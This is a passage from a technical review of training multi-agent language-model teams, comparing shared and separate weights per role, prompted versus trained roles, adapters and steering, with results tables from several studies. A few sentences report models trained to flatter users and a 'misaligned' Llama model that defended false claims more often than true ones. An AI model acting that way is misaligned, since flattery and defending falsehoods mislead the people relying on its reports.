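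This did not hold for every behaviour. When Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained models to flatter the user, the flattery spread almost fully to other fields whichever layers they trained. How deep a change goes therefore depends on the trait and which layers are trained, as well as on whether the weights changed.

Training for one purpose can also weaken roles later assigned by prompt. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that RL on tasks with checkable answers makes a model's performance on such tasks less sensitive to persona prompts, but can also make the model less faithful to an assigned character. Some of the evidence comes from comparing public model families, which differ in many ways besides their use of RL. If the effect is real, a model trained heavily on mathematics and code might work more consistently across role prompts but be less distinctive when prompted to act as a critic.

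### From characters to working roles

None of these experiments involved a planner, critic or coder, so anything they suggest about a team is an inference. The truth-probe results are especially hard to apply to a team because playing Darwin requires a model to assert things it represents as false, whereas a critic's job is to report what the model takes to be true. A prompted critic could therefore be excellent without any change in how the model represents faulty code.

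The challenge test transfers more naturally, because when a critic reports a fault, the coder will often reply that the code is fine, which is the same kind of pressure as "Are you sure?". If SFT on sample reviews works like SFT on Darwin's small talk, the critic might keep its severe tone but withdraw the finding. Training examples in which a critic defends a correct finding against a mistaken objection would address this more directly than more examples of the tone.

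A critic that defends more of its findings is not always better, because the coder is sometimes right. The misaligned Llama model defended false claims more often than true ones, but it would have looked firm in a test that counted only how often it defended its claims. A useful test would therefore measure separately how often a critic defends its correct findings and its mistaken ones.

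## Training a team: one shared model or separate weights per role

Critics and coders depend on each other's work, so some researchers train them together, and each role adapts as its partner changes. The roles can share one set of weights or have separate weights. Experiments with teams that solve mathematics problems, write code and search for information have found advantages for both approaches.

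### One training step

Suppose a generator and an evaluator work on a mathematics problem. The generator writes a solution. The evaluator accepts it or returns it with criticism, and the generator can make up to three attempts. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained such a team with RL, in steps like this:

1. The team works on each of 64 problems eight times. Each complete run, from the first solution to the final answer, is an episode.
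2. A program checks the final answer. Every output in the episode gets the same reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever role wrote it.
3. For each problem and role, the training program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is A, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage an output.
4. The program updates the weights.

If two of the eight episodes succeed and all eight have the same number of turns, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each output then has an A of 1.73 in a successful episode and −0.58 in a failed one. Training therefore encourages a wrong first solution if the team later corrected it, and discourages a justified rejection if the team never found the answer.

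Let G be the sum of A × g(y) over the generator's outputs, where g(y) is the gradient defined earlier, and let E be the same sum for the evaluator. Leaving out the optimizer's rescaling, the update with shared weights is

Δw = η × (G + E).

With separate adapters there are two updates:

Δw_G = η × G and Δw_E = η × E.

With shared weights, each role learns from the other's outputs, which helps when G and E point in similar directions and hurts when they conflict. With separate weights, the evaluator can influence the generator only by adding criticism to its context and determining whether it gets another attempt.

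### Thirty-six trained teams

Zeng and colleagues compared the generator and evaluator with two other kinds of team. In the voting team, three voters solve the problem independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In the orchestrator team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer. The researchers trained all three teams in 36 combinations, on either mathematics or code, with Qwen3 models of three sizes, and with either one shared LoRA adapter or one adapter per role type.

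All 36 improved on the same team before training, but a team can improve just because its model has become better at mathematics. The researchers therefore also trained a single model to solve the problems alone, using RL, and placed its adapter in every role of the untrained team. A team that beats this control has gained something from training as a team. These are the results for the generator and evaluator, each at its best checkpoint:

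| Task and model size | Untrained team | Control: model trained alone in every role | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion | 11.3% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 48.4% | 50.5% | 57.6% |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 48.2% | 71.9% | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Code, 0.6 billion | 6.5% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 15.3% |
| Code, 1.7 billion | 12.0% | 19.6% | 16.2% | 22.7% |
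| Code, 4 billion | 25.5% | 39.3% | 38.1% | 30.3% |

With separate weights, the team beat the control in five of the six cases, by 3.1 to 9.1 points. In the sixth, which used the largest model on code, it scored 9.0 points lower than the control. The separate-weights run ended at step 160, while the shared run reached its best score at step 230. At a comparable stage, the difference between the two runs was within noise.

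With shared weights, the generator and evaluator beat the control by about 2 points in two cases, roughly the size of the noise between checkpoints. None of the voting or orchestrator teams beat it by more than 1.6 points, and one lost by 11.6. Zeng and colleagues conclude that only the generator and evaluator with separate weights gained from training as a team. But they trained each combination only once, and chose each best checkpoint using the same problems they used to score it.

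### The strategy the generator and evaluator learned

In the mathematics experiments, each response was limited to 5,120 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter generator hit this limit in 4% of its first attempts before training and in 60% after training with separate weights. The share of first attempts that were correct fell from 47% to 40%, so the generator would seem to have got worse if it were tested alone on one attempt.

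The team's final accuracy, however, was 75%. When the generator finished a first attempt, it was right 98% of the time. The evaluator sent back essentially all of the unfinished attempts, and the generator went on to solve 503 of those 838 problems. The team ended up failing only 2 of the 563 problems it had solved on the first attempt. The generator had learned to finish early only when its answer was probably right, and the evaluator had learned to give it more time otherwise.

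This strategy partly works around the token limit. To find out how much each role contributed, Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that continues any unfinished attempt. They also tested the model trained alone, first with the same retries and then with a single response and a higher token limit.

| System, on mathematics | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
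| Model trained alone, one response | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Model trained alone, with the retry rule | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Model trained alone, one response of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| Team's generator, with the retry rule | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Team's generator and evaluator | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |

For the largest model, most of the team's advantage came from being able to write more text. The model trained alone did slightly better than the team when it could write a longer response, and it used about half as many tokens in total. At 1.7 billion parameters, joint training itself helped the generator, which beat the model trained alone by 4.5 points under the same retry rule. At both sizes, the fixed rule did about as well as the trained evaluator.

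Only the smallest team needed its evaluator, which had partly taken over the generator's job. In 344 of the 408 problems the team solved after a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. A developer who judged the roles by their names would miss this. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not require the evaluator to limit itself to assessing the generator's work.

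### How short outputs dominate a shared model

Teams with separate weights reached a higher best score than teams with shared weights in 8 of the 9 mathematics comparisons, though in one case by only 0.3 points. They also learned faster in nearly every comparison. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the training program averages over tokens.

The program averages the loss over the tokens of each output and then over outputs. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with shared weights, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' 2,241. Each of the aggregator's tokens therefore counted about 14 times as much as a voter's.

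Gradients from different tokens also partly cancel, so the average over a long output tends to be smaller. If the token gradients were equally large and independent, the size of their average would fall with the square root of the number of tokens. The average gradient of a 163-token output would then be about 3.7 times as large as that of a 2,241-token output.

The aggregator wrote a quarter of the team's outputs but accounted for 76% to 90% of the sum of the two roles' gradient sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter voting team, its share was at least 91%. When the voting team wrote code, the two roles' outputs were about equally long, and the aggregator's share of the gradient was close to a quarter.

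The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant when the roles had separate weights, but it could change only the aggregator's adapter. With shared weights, it also largely determined how the voters changed. The shared adapter learned slowly even though, in most comparisons, it moved farther per training step than any of the separate adapters, so the size of a weight change was again a poor guide to how much a role had learned.

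To correct the imbalance, the researchers multiplied each output's loss by the average output length for its role, divided by the average length of all outputs. With the lengths above, the average over one aggregator output and three voter outputs is about 1,722 tokens, so the aggregator's loss is multiplied by 0.09 and the voters' by 1.30.

The reweighted team needed 136 training steps, and the ordinary shared team 281, to make 90% of the gain that both achieved. In a similar comparison, the team with separate weights needed 109. Reweighting closed 56% of the early gap between the shared and separate voters, so the original weighting probably explains much of the shared voters' slow start, but not all. Reweighting also made the team decline later in training, as the team with separate weights had.

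### Why separate weights can drift

The voting and orchestrator teams have what Zeng and colleagues call a parallel role, in which several instances work side by side. The three voters share one adapter even when the team has separate weights, because they have the same job. In the two larger models, these teams' mathematics scores rose and then fell. The voting team's score with the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215.

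The cause seems to be the number of updates. The training program updates an adapter after every 512 outputs. A training step has 512 episodes, each with one aggregator output and three voter outputs, so the aggregator's adapter gets one update and the voters' adapter gets three. The voters' adapter then tended to keep moving in the same direction, and its outputs became more random. This randomness is measured by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over next tokens. In the 1.7-billion-parameter team, the voters' entropy eventually rose to about 12 times its early value.

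The researchers varied the training of that team:

| Training of the voting team, 1.7 billion parameters | Best score | Training step | Score at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 48.6% | 400 | 46.5% |
| Shared weights, reweighted by length | 49.2% | 190 | 34.7% |
| Separate weights | 50.9% | 190 | 40.7% |
| Separate weights, one voter update per step | 60.9% | 470 | 54.2% |

Combining the three voter updates into one kept the initial speed of learning, and no decline appeared during the run. The change may only have postponed the decline, because the new run stopped after 500 updates and the original voters did not peak until 570.

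A decline also occurred when the researchers removed the aggregator and trained the voters' adapter alone, rewarding each answer separately. The drift therefore does not require teamwork or a shared reward. It could affect any role that receives too many updates in each step, as when several coders share an adapter.

The new run also weakens the conclusion that voting teams gain nothing from joint training. Its best score was 60.9%, compared with 50.2% for the control and 57.8% for a majority vote over three answers by the model trained alone. The comparison is uneven because both of those figures use a checkpoint from step 290, and the model trained alone kept improving until step 390, when it scored 53.9% with one response. But changing how often the optimizer updated one adapter raised the team's best score by 10 points, more than most of the differences between shared and separate weights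 in the study.

The result also depends on when the runs are compared. At the last step that both runs reached, shared weights led in five of the nine mathematics comparisons, though two of those leads were under 2 points. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint would usually choose separate weights, while one who trains for a fixed number of steps might choose shared weights.

### Other comparisons of shared and separate weights

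Zhao and colleagues, whose method compares only outputs from the same role, turn and history, trained teams with one shared model and teams with separate weights per role on several tasks. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, did the same with complete models instead of adapters. In the table below, Zhao and colleagues' teams are the coder with a tester and the reasoner with a tool user. The scores are averages over three to seven sets of problems.

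| Team | Model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder and tester | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Coder and tester | Qwen3-8B | 31.4% | 32.6% |
| Reasoner and tool user, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Reasoner and tool user, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Solver and verifier, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Solver and verifier, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 60.7% |
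| Verifier, searcher and answerer | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7% | 36.9% |
| Verifier, searcher and answerer | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% | 43.8% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that whether agents should share weights depends on their roles. Writing code and writing tests are different jobs, so separate weights let each agent specialize. A reasoner and a tool user both have to reason about mathematics, so with shared weights they can learn from each other's outputs. This explanation fits the results for their smaller model, but in their larger one separate weights did better on mathematics too. The larger model's mathematics result comes from two competition sets of 30 problems each, so a 7-point difference on either is about two problems.

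Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. On mathematics, moving to a larger model favoured separate weights in Zhao and colleagues' team but shared weights in Feng and colleagues'. Most differences in the table are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

Feng and colleagues found a much larger effect from the way the training program calculates A. The standard version of the algorithm, GRPO, uses the average and standard deviation of the reward over all episodes for every agent. This causes trouble when agents take part in different episodes. Let μ and σ be that overall average and standard deviation, and let μ_k and σ_k be the same quantities over the outputs of agent k. The expected squared size of the agent's gradient is then multiplied by approximately

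(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ².

Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten episodes and calls its searcher in only two, the failed one and a successful one. Then μ is 0.9 and σ² is 0.09, while μ_k is 0.5 and σ_k² is 0.25. The factor is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6, so the searcher receives unusually large updates. Its average A is −1.33, even though one of its two episodes succeeded. *Dr. MAS* instead uses each agent's own average and standard deviation, which makes the factor 1 and the average A zero.

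With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter search team scored 41.5% with shared weights but only 28.0% with separate weights, because the separately trained agents had learned to stop calling the searcher. With the new calculation, separate weights scored 43.8%. Poor results with separate weights can therefore come from unstable training, caused by the size of the updates, rather than from the separation itself. Zeng and colleagues already normalized rewards by role, so this does not explain the drift in their voters.

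Separate weights also let a developer combine different models. When Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier and used 3-billion-parameter models for the searcher and answerer, the team performed almost as well as with three large models.

### A searcher and a generator

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, gave the roles different rewards. Their searcher collects documents, and their generator answers a question from them or abstains. The searcher earns a reward only if the documents contain enough information and the generator chooses to answer, even if that answer is wrong. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the documents are sufficient, or for abstaining when they are not.

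Park and colleagues used shared weights in their main experiments, but they also compared one shared LoRA adapter with two separate ones on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters then overtook it and their lead kept growing. The researchers suggest that the roles first benefit from each other's outputs and later interfere with each other as they specialize.

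This explanation is plausible, but the two set-ups also had different learning rates. The shared adapter had a rank of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The separate adapters each had a rank of 32, and the researchers tuned their learning rates for stability, using 0.000002 for the searcher and 0.00001 for the generator. The searcher's lower rate might explain both the slow start and the later advantage, so the crossing curves alone can't show that the roles had started to interfere with each other.

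In Zeng and colleagues' teams, separate weights usually performed better from the start. The two studies differ in their rewards, tasks and training algorithms, any of which could explain the different results. Together they suggest that a few dozen training steps are too few for a developer to choose between shared and separate weights, since the one that performs better early may not stay ahead.

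### Copies that learn from their own debates

The same question arises with supervised fine-tuning. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of one model as generators and others as critics. Three generators answer a mathematics question independently. Three critics then read a summary of the other answers and write revised ones, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

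The vote also takes the place of an answer key in training:

- Each generator trains on its own first answers that agreed with the final vote.
- Each critic trains on its own debates that ended with the majority answer. Some began with a different answer, so the critic practises correcting mistakes. Others began with the same answer, so it also practises keeping an answer that was right.

The trained copies then hold new debates, which provide the data for the next round. On the three easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, a team of Phi-3 models scored 58.8% after one round and 66.0% after five. A team of Mistral models rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers instead trained a single model on the answers that agreed with the vote, its accuracy stopped improving after the first round and then fell.

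Training the critics helped in all four models tested. After one round, teams with trained generators but no trained critics scored 2.2 to 9.8 points lower on MATH than the full teams. The smallest difference, for Phi-3, is about as large as the uncertainty in each score.

Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to diversity. They found that the probability one critic assigned to the others' answers fell from round to round, so the critics were writing less and less alike. When they trained a single model instead, its answers became more alike.

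This is good evidence that separate weights can keep a group of models varied, which makes a majority vote more useful, but it is weaker evidence for specialized roles. The three critics had the same job and each trained on its own writing, so their styles would probably have diverged even if none had become better at criticism. The researchers did not swap a trained generator and a trained critic to see whether the team performed worse.

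### Specialization or adaptation to the workflow?

A role could specialize by developing an internal ability that the other roles lack, or it could adapt to the team by learning a simple convention, such as when to stop or whose answer to copy. Both can raise a team's score, but most of the evidence from these studies suggests that roles adapt rather than specialize.

In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, when each solution was graded separately, the voters averaged 9.7 points below the model trained alone and the workers 11.8. The agents that made the final decision mostly learned simple rules. The trained aggregator scored about the same as a majority vote over the voters' answers, except in the largest model with separate weights, where it scored 3.1 points higher. When the largest team's synthesizer wrote only an answer and the workers had a clear favourite, it copied that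 favourite in 519 of 523 cases.

The evaluator may have learned to check whether a solution was complete rather than correct. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator rejected 464 of 692 finished but wrong solutions and 137 of 668 correct ones. After training with separate weights, it rejected 1 of 11 wrong solutions and 5 of 548 correct ones. Eleven cases are too few to show that it had lost the ability to find errors, but its partner now produced so few finished but wrong solutions that the evaluator rarely needed that ability.

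The strongest evidence for specialization is the experiment described earlier, in which Zhao and colleagues swapped the weights of two path-finding agents and the team's accuracy fell sharply. The agents had clearly become different, but one wrote programs while the other checked the results and chose the moves, so the swap could have failed just because each agent produced output in the wrong form.

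A second experiment on the same task suggests that the agents had mainly adapted to each other. Agents trained alone solved 11.0% and 14.5% of the tasks, and only 16.0% when they worked together. In the main results, jointly trained teams solved 96.0% with shared weights and 97.0% with separate weights, so the agents needed joint training but not separate weights.

Shared weights can also support role-specific behaviour in Zeng and colleagues' teams. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator accepted all 49 unfinished wrong solutions it received. After training, the evaluator with its own weights sent back 90% of such solutions, and the one that shared its weights with the generator sent back 96%. The role prompt was enough to make the shared model send back unfinished solutions as evaluator and write solutions as generator.

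The agents may still have specialized internally, because these studies measured accuracy, output probabilities, gradients and weight changes but did not probe what the agents represented. Gradient shares show which role contributes most to the weight updates, and rising entropy shows that an agent's outputs are becoming more random, but neither shows whether an evaluator represents errors differently from a generator. Researchers could test this by giving both adapters the same solutions, including finished wrong ones and unfinished ones with sound reasoning, and training probes for correctness and completeness. If the evaluator's adapter improved only the completeness probe, it would have learned to recognize whether a solution is finished, but not whether it is correct.

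## When to prompt a role and when to train it

Training a role takes data, computing time and upkeep, so a trained specialist has to outperform the best version of the same agent that is easy to build and maintain. For the booking team's planner, coder and critic, that version is a prompted model. Besides a job title, the prompt can include a working procedure and tool output, both of which may be more useful than the title.

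### Job titles, tools and procedures

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model and the tasks fixed and varied only the role. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a machine-learning program for each of five datasets, then ran the programs and scored the predictions. They gave the model either no role or one of four job titles: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer.

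The researchers repeated these conditions with a tool that describes the dataset, including each column's type and how much data is missing, and again with written instructions on how an expert would proceed. The first four columns of the table below give F1 scores in percent, and the last gives the average error, where lower is better. Each range spans the results for the four titles.

| Condition | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert | Utility (error) |
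|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 | 0.067 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 | 0.067 |
| Tool, no role | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 | 0.068 |
| Tool and job title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 | 0.049–0.070 |
| Procedure, no role | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 0.067 |
| Procedure and job title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 | 0.067–0.068 |

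No job title on its own changed an F1 score by more than half a point. The tool raised the WiFi score by almost 25 points without a title, but it lowered the EU-IT score by more than 9 and made little difference on Yelp and Volkert. Orogat and colleagues suggest that on EU-IT the tool's report led the model to columns it couldn't use well. The written procedure helped most, adding 54 points on Yelp and 29 on Volkert, again without a title.

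With the tool, the WiFi score ranged from 62.0 for the data scientist role to 78.6 for the researcher role. Each score comes from a single run, so the spread may be chance and is not a strong reason to choose titles carefully. The perfect scores on Yelp, where the program predicts star ratings, are suspicious because one of the columns may reveal the rating. The tests also used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

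A tool also helps only if the agent uses it. In a trip-planning example from the same study, GPT-4o-mini never called a search tool that its prompt described as optional, and produced no valid plan. It called the tool when the prompt described it as the way to find prices. Claude Opus 5 called it in both cases. For the booking team, the safest design is a workflow that always runs the tests and puts the results in the critic's context.

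A planner's prompt can hurt performance if it demands a rigid format. CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, has a planning step that requires the plan to fit a fixed schema. With this step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics fell from 13.0% to 3.4%, and 84.7% of its outputs broke the schema. When the model could write its plan freely, the score rose to 28.7%. Claude Opus 5 and two GPT-5.6 models never broke the schema, but planning did not raise their scores by more than 0.2 points on any of three tests. These tests used short questions that the models could mostly answer without a plan, so a planner may still be worthwhile on a longer job, such as building a website.

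### One agent or a team

Before training separate roles, a developer should check that the team beats a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five designs of prompted team. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. The single agent could use the whole budget, while the team had to divide it.

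In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and another agent combines the results. In a second design, agents solve the parts in parallel. The team with parallel roles has two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the remaining designs, two agents debate, or several answer independently and a judge picks one. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

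| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

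At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent had the best average, but by 10,000 tokens its lead over parallel roles was only 0.3 points. The result also depended on the model. On the harder set of questions, at 10,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and at most 36.0% in a team. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in a debate, a difference that Tran and Kiela consider within statistical uncertainty.

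Their explanation comes from information theory. Agents in a team compute the messages they pass on from the same context that a single agent can read in full, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does, and they may contain less. The single agent has an advantage only if it uses that context well. To test this, the researchers corrupted the context of a Qwen model. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did clearly better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is more like the cluttered transcript of a long coding job, the single agent stayed ahead.

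The study covered only text questions that need no tools, and its main comparison used Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, all now old. Its budget also excluded prompts, so it did not count the messages a team rereads. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports mixed results on writing programs whose correctness a computer can verify. With Gemini 3, splitting the work into subgoals for several agents did much better than having one agent work step by step, but it did worse with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

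A fair comparison also has to allow the single agent several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the agent could answer several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

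k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers. Here r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 6 + 3 = 9, so the debate should compete with a vote over nine answers. Programs don't lend themselves to a majority vote, so for open-ended work Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which one extra call reads all the candidates and produces the final version.

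Communication can add information when agents have different evidence, for example when a critic has test results that the coder lacks. But the agents still have to share that evidence and use it. In one of the *PACE* experiments, agents that each had part of the evidence debated four-choice questions and scored below chance.

### Adapters on one frozen base

If a role needs training, the team can still run on one base model. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a planner and a "grounder" as two rank-16 adapters on a frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The system operates ParaView, a program for visualizing simulation data. The planner turns a user's request into a list of actions, and the grounder turns those actions into code that ParaView can run. The system sends each model call to the adapter for the relevant role.

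The researchers tested 50 tasks three times each. The untrained model never succeeded when its prompt contained only the user's goal, but it succeeded in 82 of 150 attempts when the prompt also described ParaView's current state, commands and capabilities. The next table starts from that full prompt. For the last column, the system also looked up relevant instructions in a database that the researchers built from manuals, tutorials and recorded use of the program.

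| Adapters in use | Successes out of 150 | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 93 |
| Planner | 89 | 89 |
| Grounder | 110 | 109 |
| Both | 106 | 112 |

Better information in the prompt accounted for the first 82 successes, and the grounder's adapter accounted for most of the gain after that. The planner's adapter made a difference of only a few attempts, which could be chance. This may understate the value of training a planner, because the planner tested was saved after only 12 training steps, compared with 120 for the grounder.

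*MoRAgent* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides a single agent's work among a reasoner, an executor and a summarizer. The reasoner decides what to do next, the executor chooses a function and its inputs, and the summarizer reports to the user. Each role has its own group of LoRA adapters, and a fixed rule activates one group at a time. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the same data and tested how well each version called functions.

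| Training | Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.16 billion | 65.5% |
| LoRA groups for three roles | 0.16 billion | 77.6% |
| All weights, no role groups | 1.24 billion | 76.0% |

With the same number of trained parameters, the role groups beat ordinary LoRA by 12 points. About 5 of those points came from two additions to the training objective, which spread the work among the adapters and kept them different from one another. Training all the weights without role groups did almost as well, so the separation may mostly compensate for the limited capacity of a small adapter. Han and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the separation may help larger models less.

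Adapters help most where the base model fails. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026) had a base model choose among adapters as if they were tools. The adapters specialized in tasks and subjects, not team roles. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one adapter raised accuracy at writing database queries from 12.3% to 41.7%. On two mathematics tests where the base model already scored 69.2% and 86.0%, an adapter changed the scores by −2 and +2 points. Few of the adapters helped with tasks outside their field.

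The largest gain, from 0% to 84.0% on classifying legal clauses, came mainly from correcting the format, because the base model had written labels in a form that the scoring program rejected. A prompt that spelled out the required form might have achieved some of that gain. Adapters can also lower accuracy. On difficult science questions that none of them had been trained for, sending each question to an adapter lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, because the answers no longer had the required format.

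### Roles switched by steering

A single agent can also switch roles through its activations. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, trained a collection of steering vectors for a frozen model, starting from seven roles that included mathematician, software engineer, skeptic and doctor. For each question, a small network selects a few vectors and mixes them. The system then adds the mixture to the residual stream once, at the middle layer of the last prompt token. These are the average scores on five sets of questions, covering mathematics, medicine and general knowledge:

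| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| Prompted role, average of seven | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| Trained mixture of steering vectors | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Best prompted team | 69.3% | 72.4% |

The steered agent used about a twentieth as many tokens as the teams. Its advantage over prompted roles may come partly from training on rewarded answers, which the prompted roles and teams did not have. Training probably also explains why one vector at the last prompt token worked here, while Xu's untrained vectors at the same position were poor substitutes for a persona's text.

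The method requires access to the model's activations, so developers who can only reach the model through a company's API can't use it. It also keeps the same mixture for the whole answer. Steering could make an agent reason a little more like a skeptic, but the booking team's critic would still need a separate turn to read the finished program and respond to it.

### The cost of three specialists

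An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A specialist with a rank-16 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers adds 131,072 parameters per matrix, or about 16.8 million across all 128 matrices. These take about 34 MB at the same precision.

| Team | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| Three prompted roles | 16 GB |
| Three adapters on one base | 16.1 GB |
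| Three full copies | 48 GB |

Switching adapters is also fast, taking less than a millisecond in Shekar and Krishnan's system. Based on these figures, storage is no reason to avoid adapters, but the table doesn't include the cached text.

If the four matrices produce the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention, the model stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each for every token in every layer. This takes 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.52 MB, per token. A 20,000-token transcript takes about 10.5 GB, and three agents with separate caches need about 31 GB, far more than their adapters do. Many newer models store keys and values of 1,024 numbers, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size.

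Agents with different adapters cannot share a cache directly, because each adapter changes the activations from which later layers compute their keys and values. In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) compared adapters for planning, acting and reflecting. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two agents' cached values for the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The part from the frozen weights was slightly more similar, at 0.97, while the parts the adapters added were almost unrelated, at 0.05.

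Jeon and colleagues therefore store the common part once and compress each agent's own part. For three agents, this cuts the cache to about a third with little loss of accuracy. The method is still approximate. *ForkKV* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that sharing becomes inexact after the first layer because the agents' activations have diverged. Each agent also has to process most of the text itself, unless all the adapters use the same matrix A.

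Prompted agents can share a cache exactly, but only for the text before their instructions diverge. A developer can arrange this by putting the plan and code first and the role text last. But the model then processes the program before it reaches the critic's instructions, so the program's tokens can't store conclusions specific to the critic's role. Li's experiments with policy rules suggest that such stored conclusions can matter.

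Training data may cost more than any of this hardware. Grosvenor and colleagues prepared 6,667 examples for their planner and 19,707 for their grounder. A small dataset can still improve accuracy substantially when the base model is weak. In Han and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 examples raised accuracy from 27.5% to 54.9%, while 90,000 raised it to 77.6%. Training runs can be short. Four of Shekar and Krishnan's adapters took about three to six hours each.

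The developer has to repeat part of this work whenever the base model changes. The old adapters do not carry over to a new model, so the developer needs three new training runs and three new evaluations. The prompts need retesting too, but they still run. A better base model may make an adapter unnecessary, especially if the adapter mainly taught the old model to follow a format.

### Checks before training a role

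Four comparisons would show whether a role needs training. All of them should use the same tasks and a similar number of tokens.

1. **A prompt baseline.** Give the untrained model the full role prompt, with a procedure and all the information the specialist would have. A comparison with a bare job title would make training look far too good.
2. **A tool baseline.** Add whatever the role could look up or run, such as documentation for the coder and test results for the critic.
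3. **A single trained agent.** Train one model or adapter on the combined data and let it do the whole job, then let it fill every role. Most of the jointly trained teams that Zeng, Wu and colleagues studied failed to beat a control of this kind clearly.
4. **A swap of roles.** Run the critic's prompt on the coder's adapter, and the coder's prompt on the critic's.

Zhao and colleagues' swapped agents may have failed only because their output was in the wrong format, so a fair swap test should keep the role prompt and convert the output to the required format before scoring it. If the coder's adapter then reviews programs as well as the critic's adapter does, the two roles can share weights. If the coder's adapter does no better than the untrained model, the critic's own training matters. Grosvenor and colleagues ran thorough prompt baselines but did not report testing a single adapter for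 both roles or a swap, so their results show that training the grounder helped, but not that the two roles needed separate weights.

The booking team's planner should probably start as a prompted role. The evidence for training a planner is weak outside formal puzzles, and a request for a booking page needs no special notation. The coder is a better candidate for training if it has to write for an unusual program, as the grounder did. But a booking page uses common programming languages, so training may add little to a strong base model.

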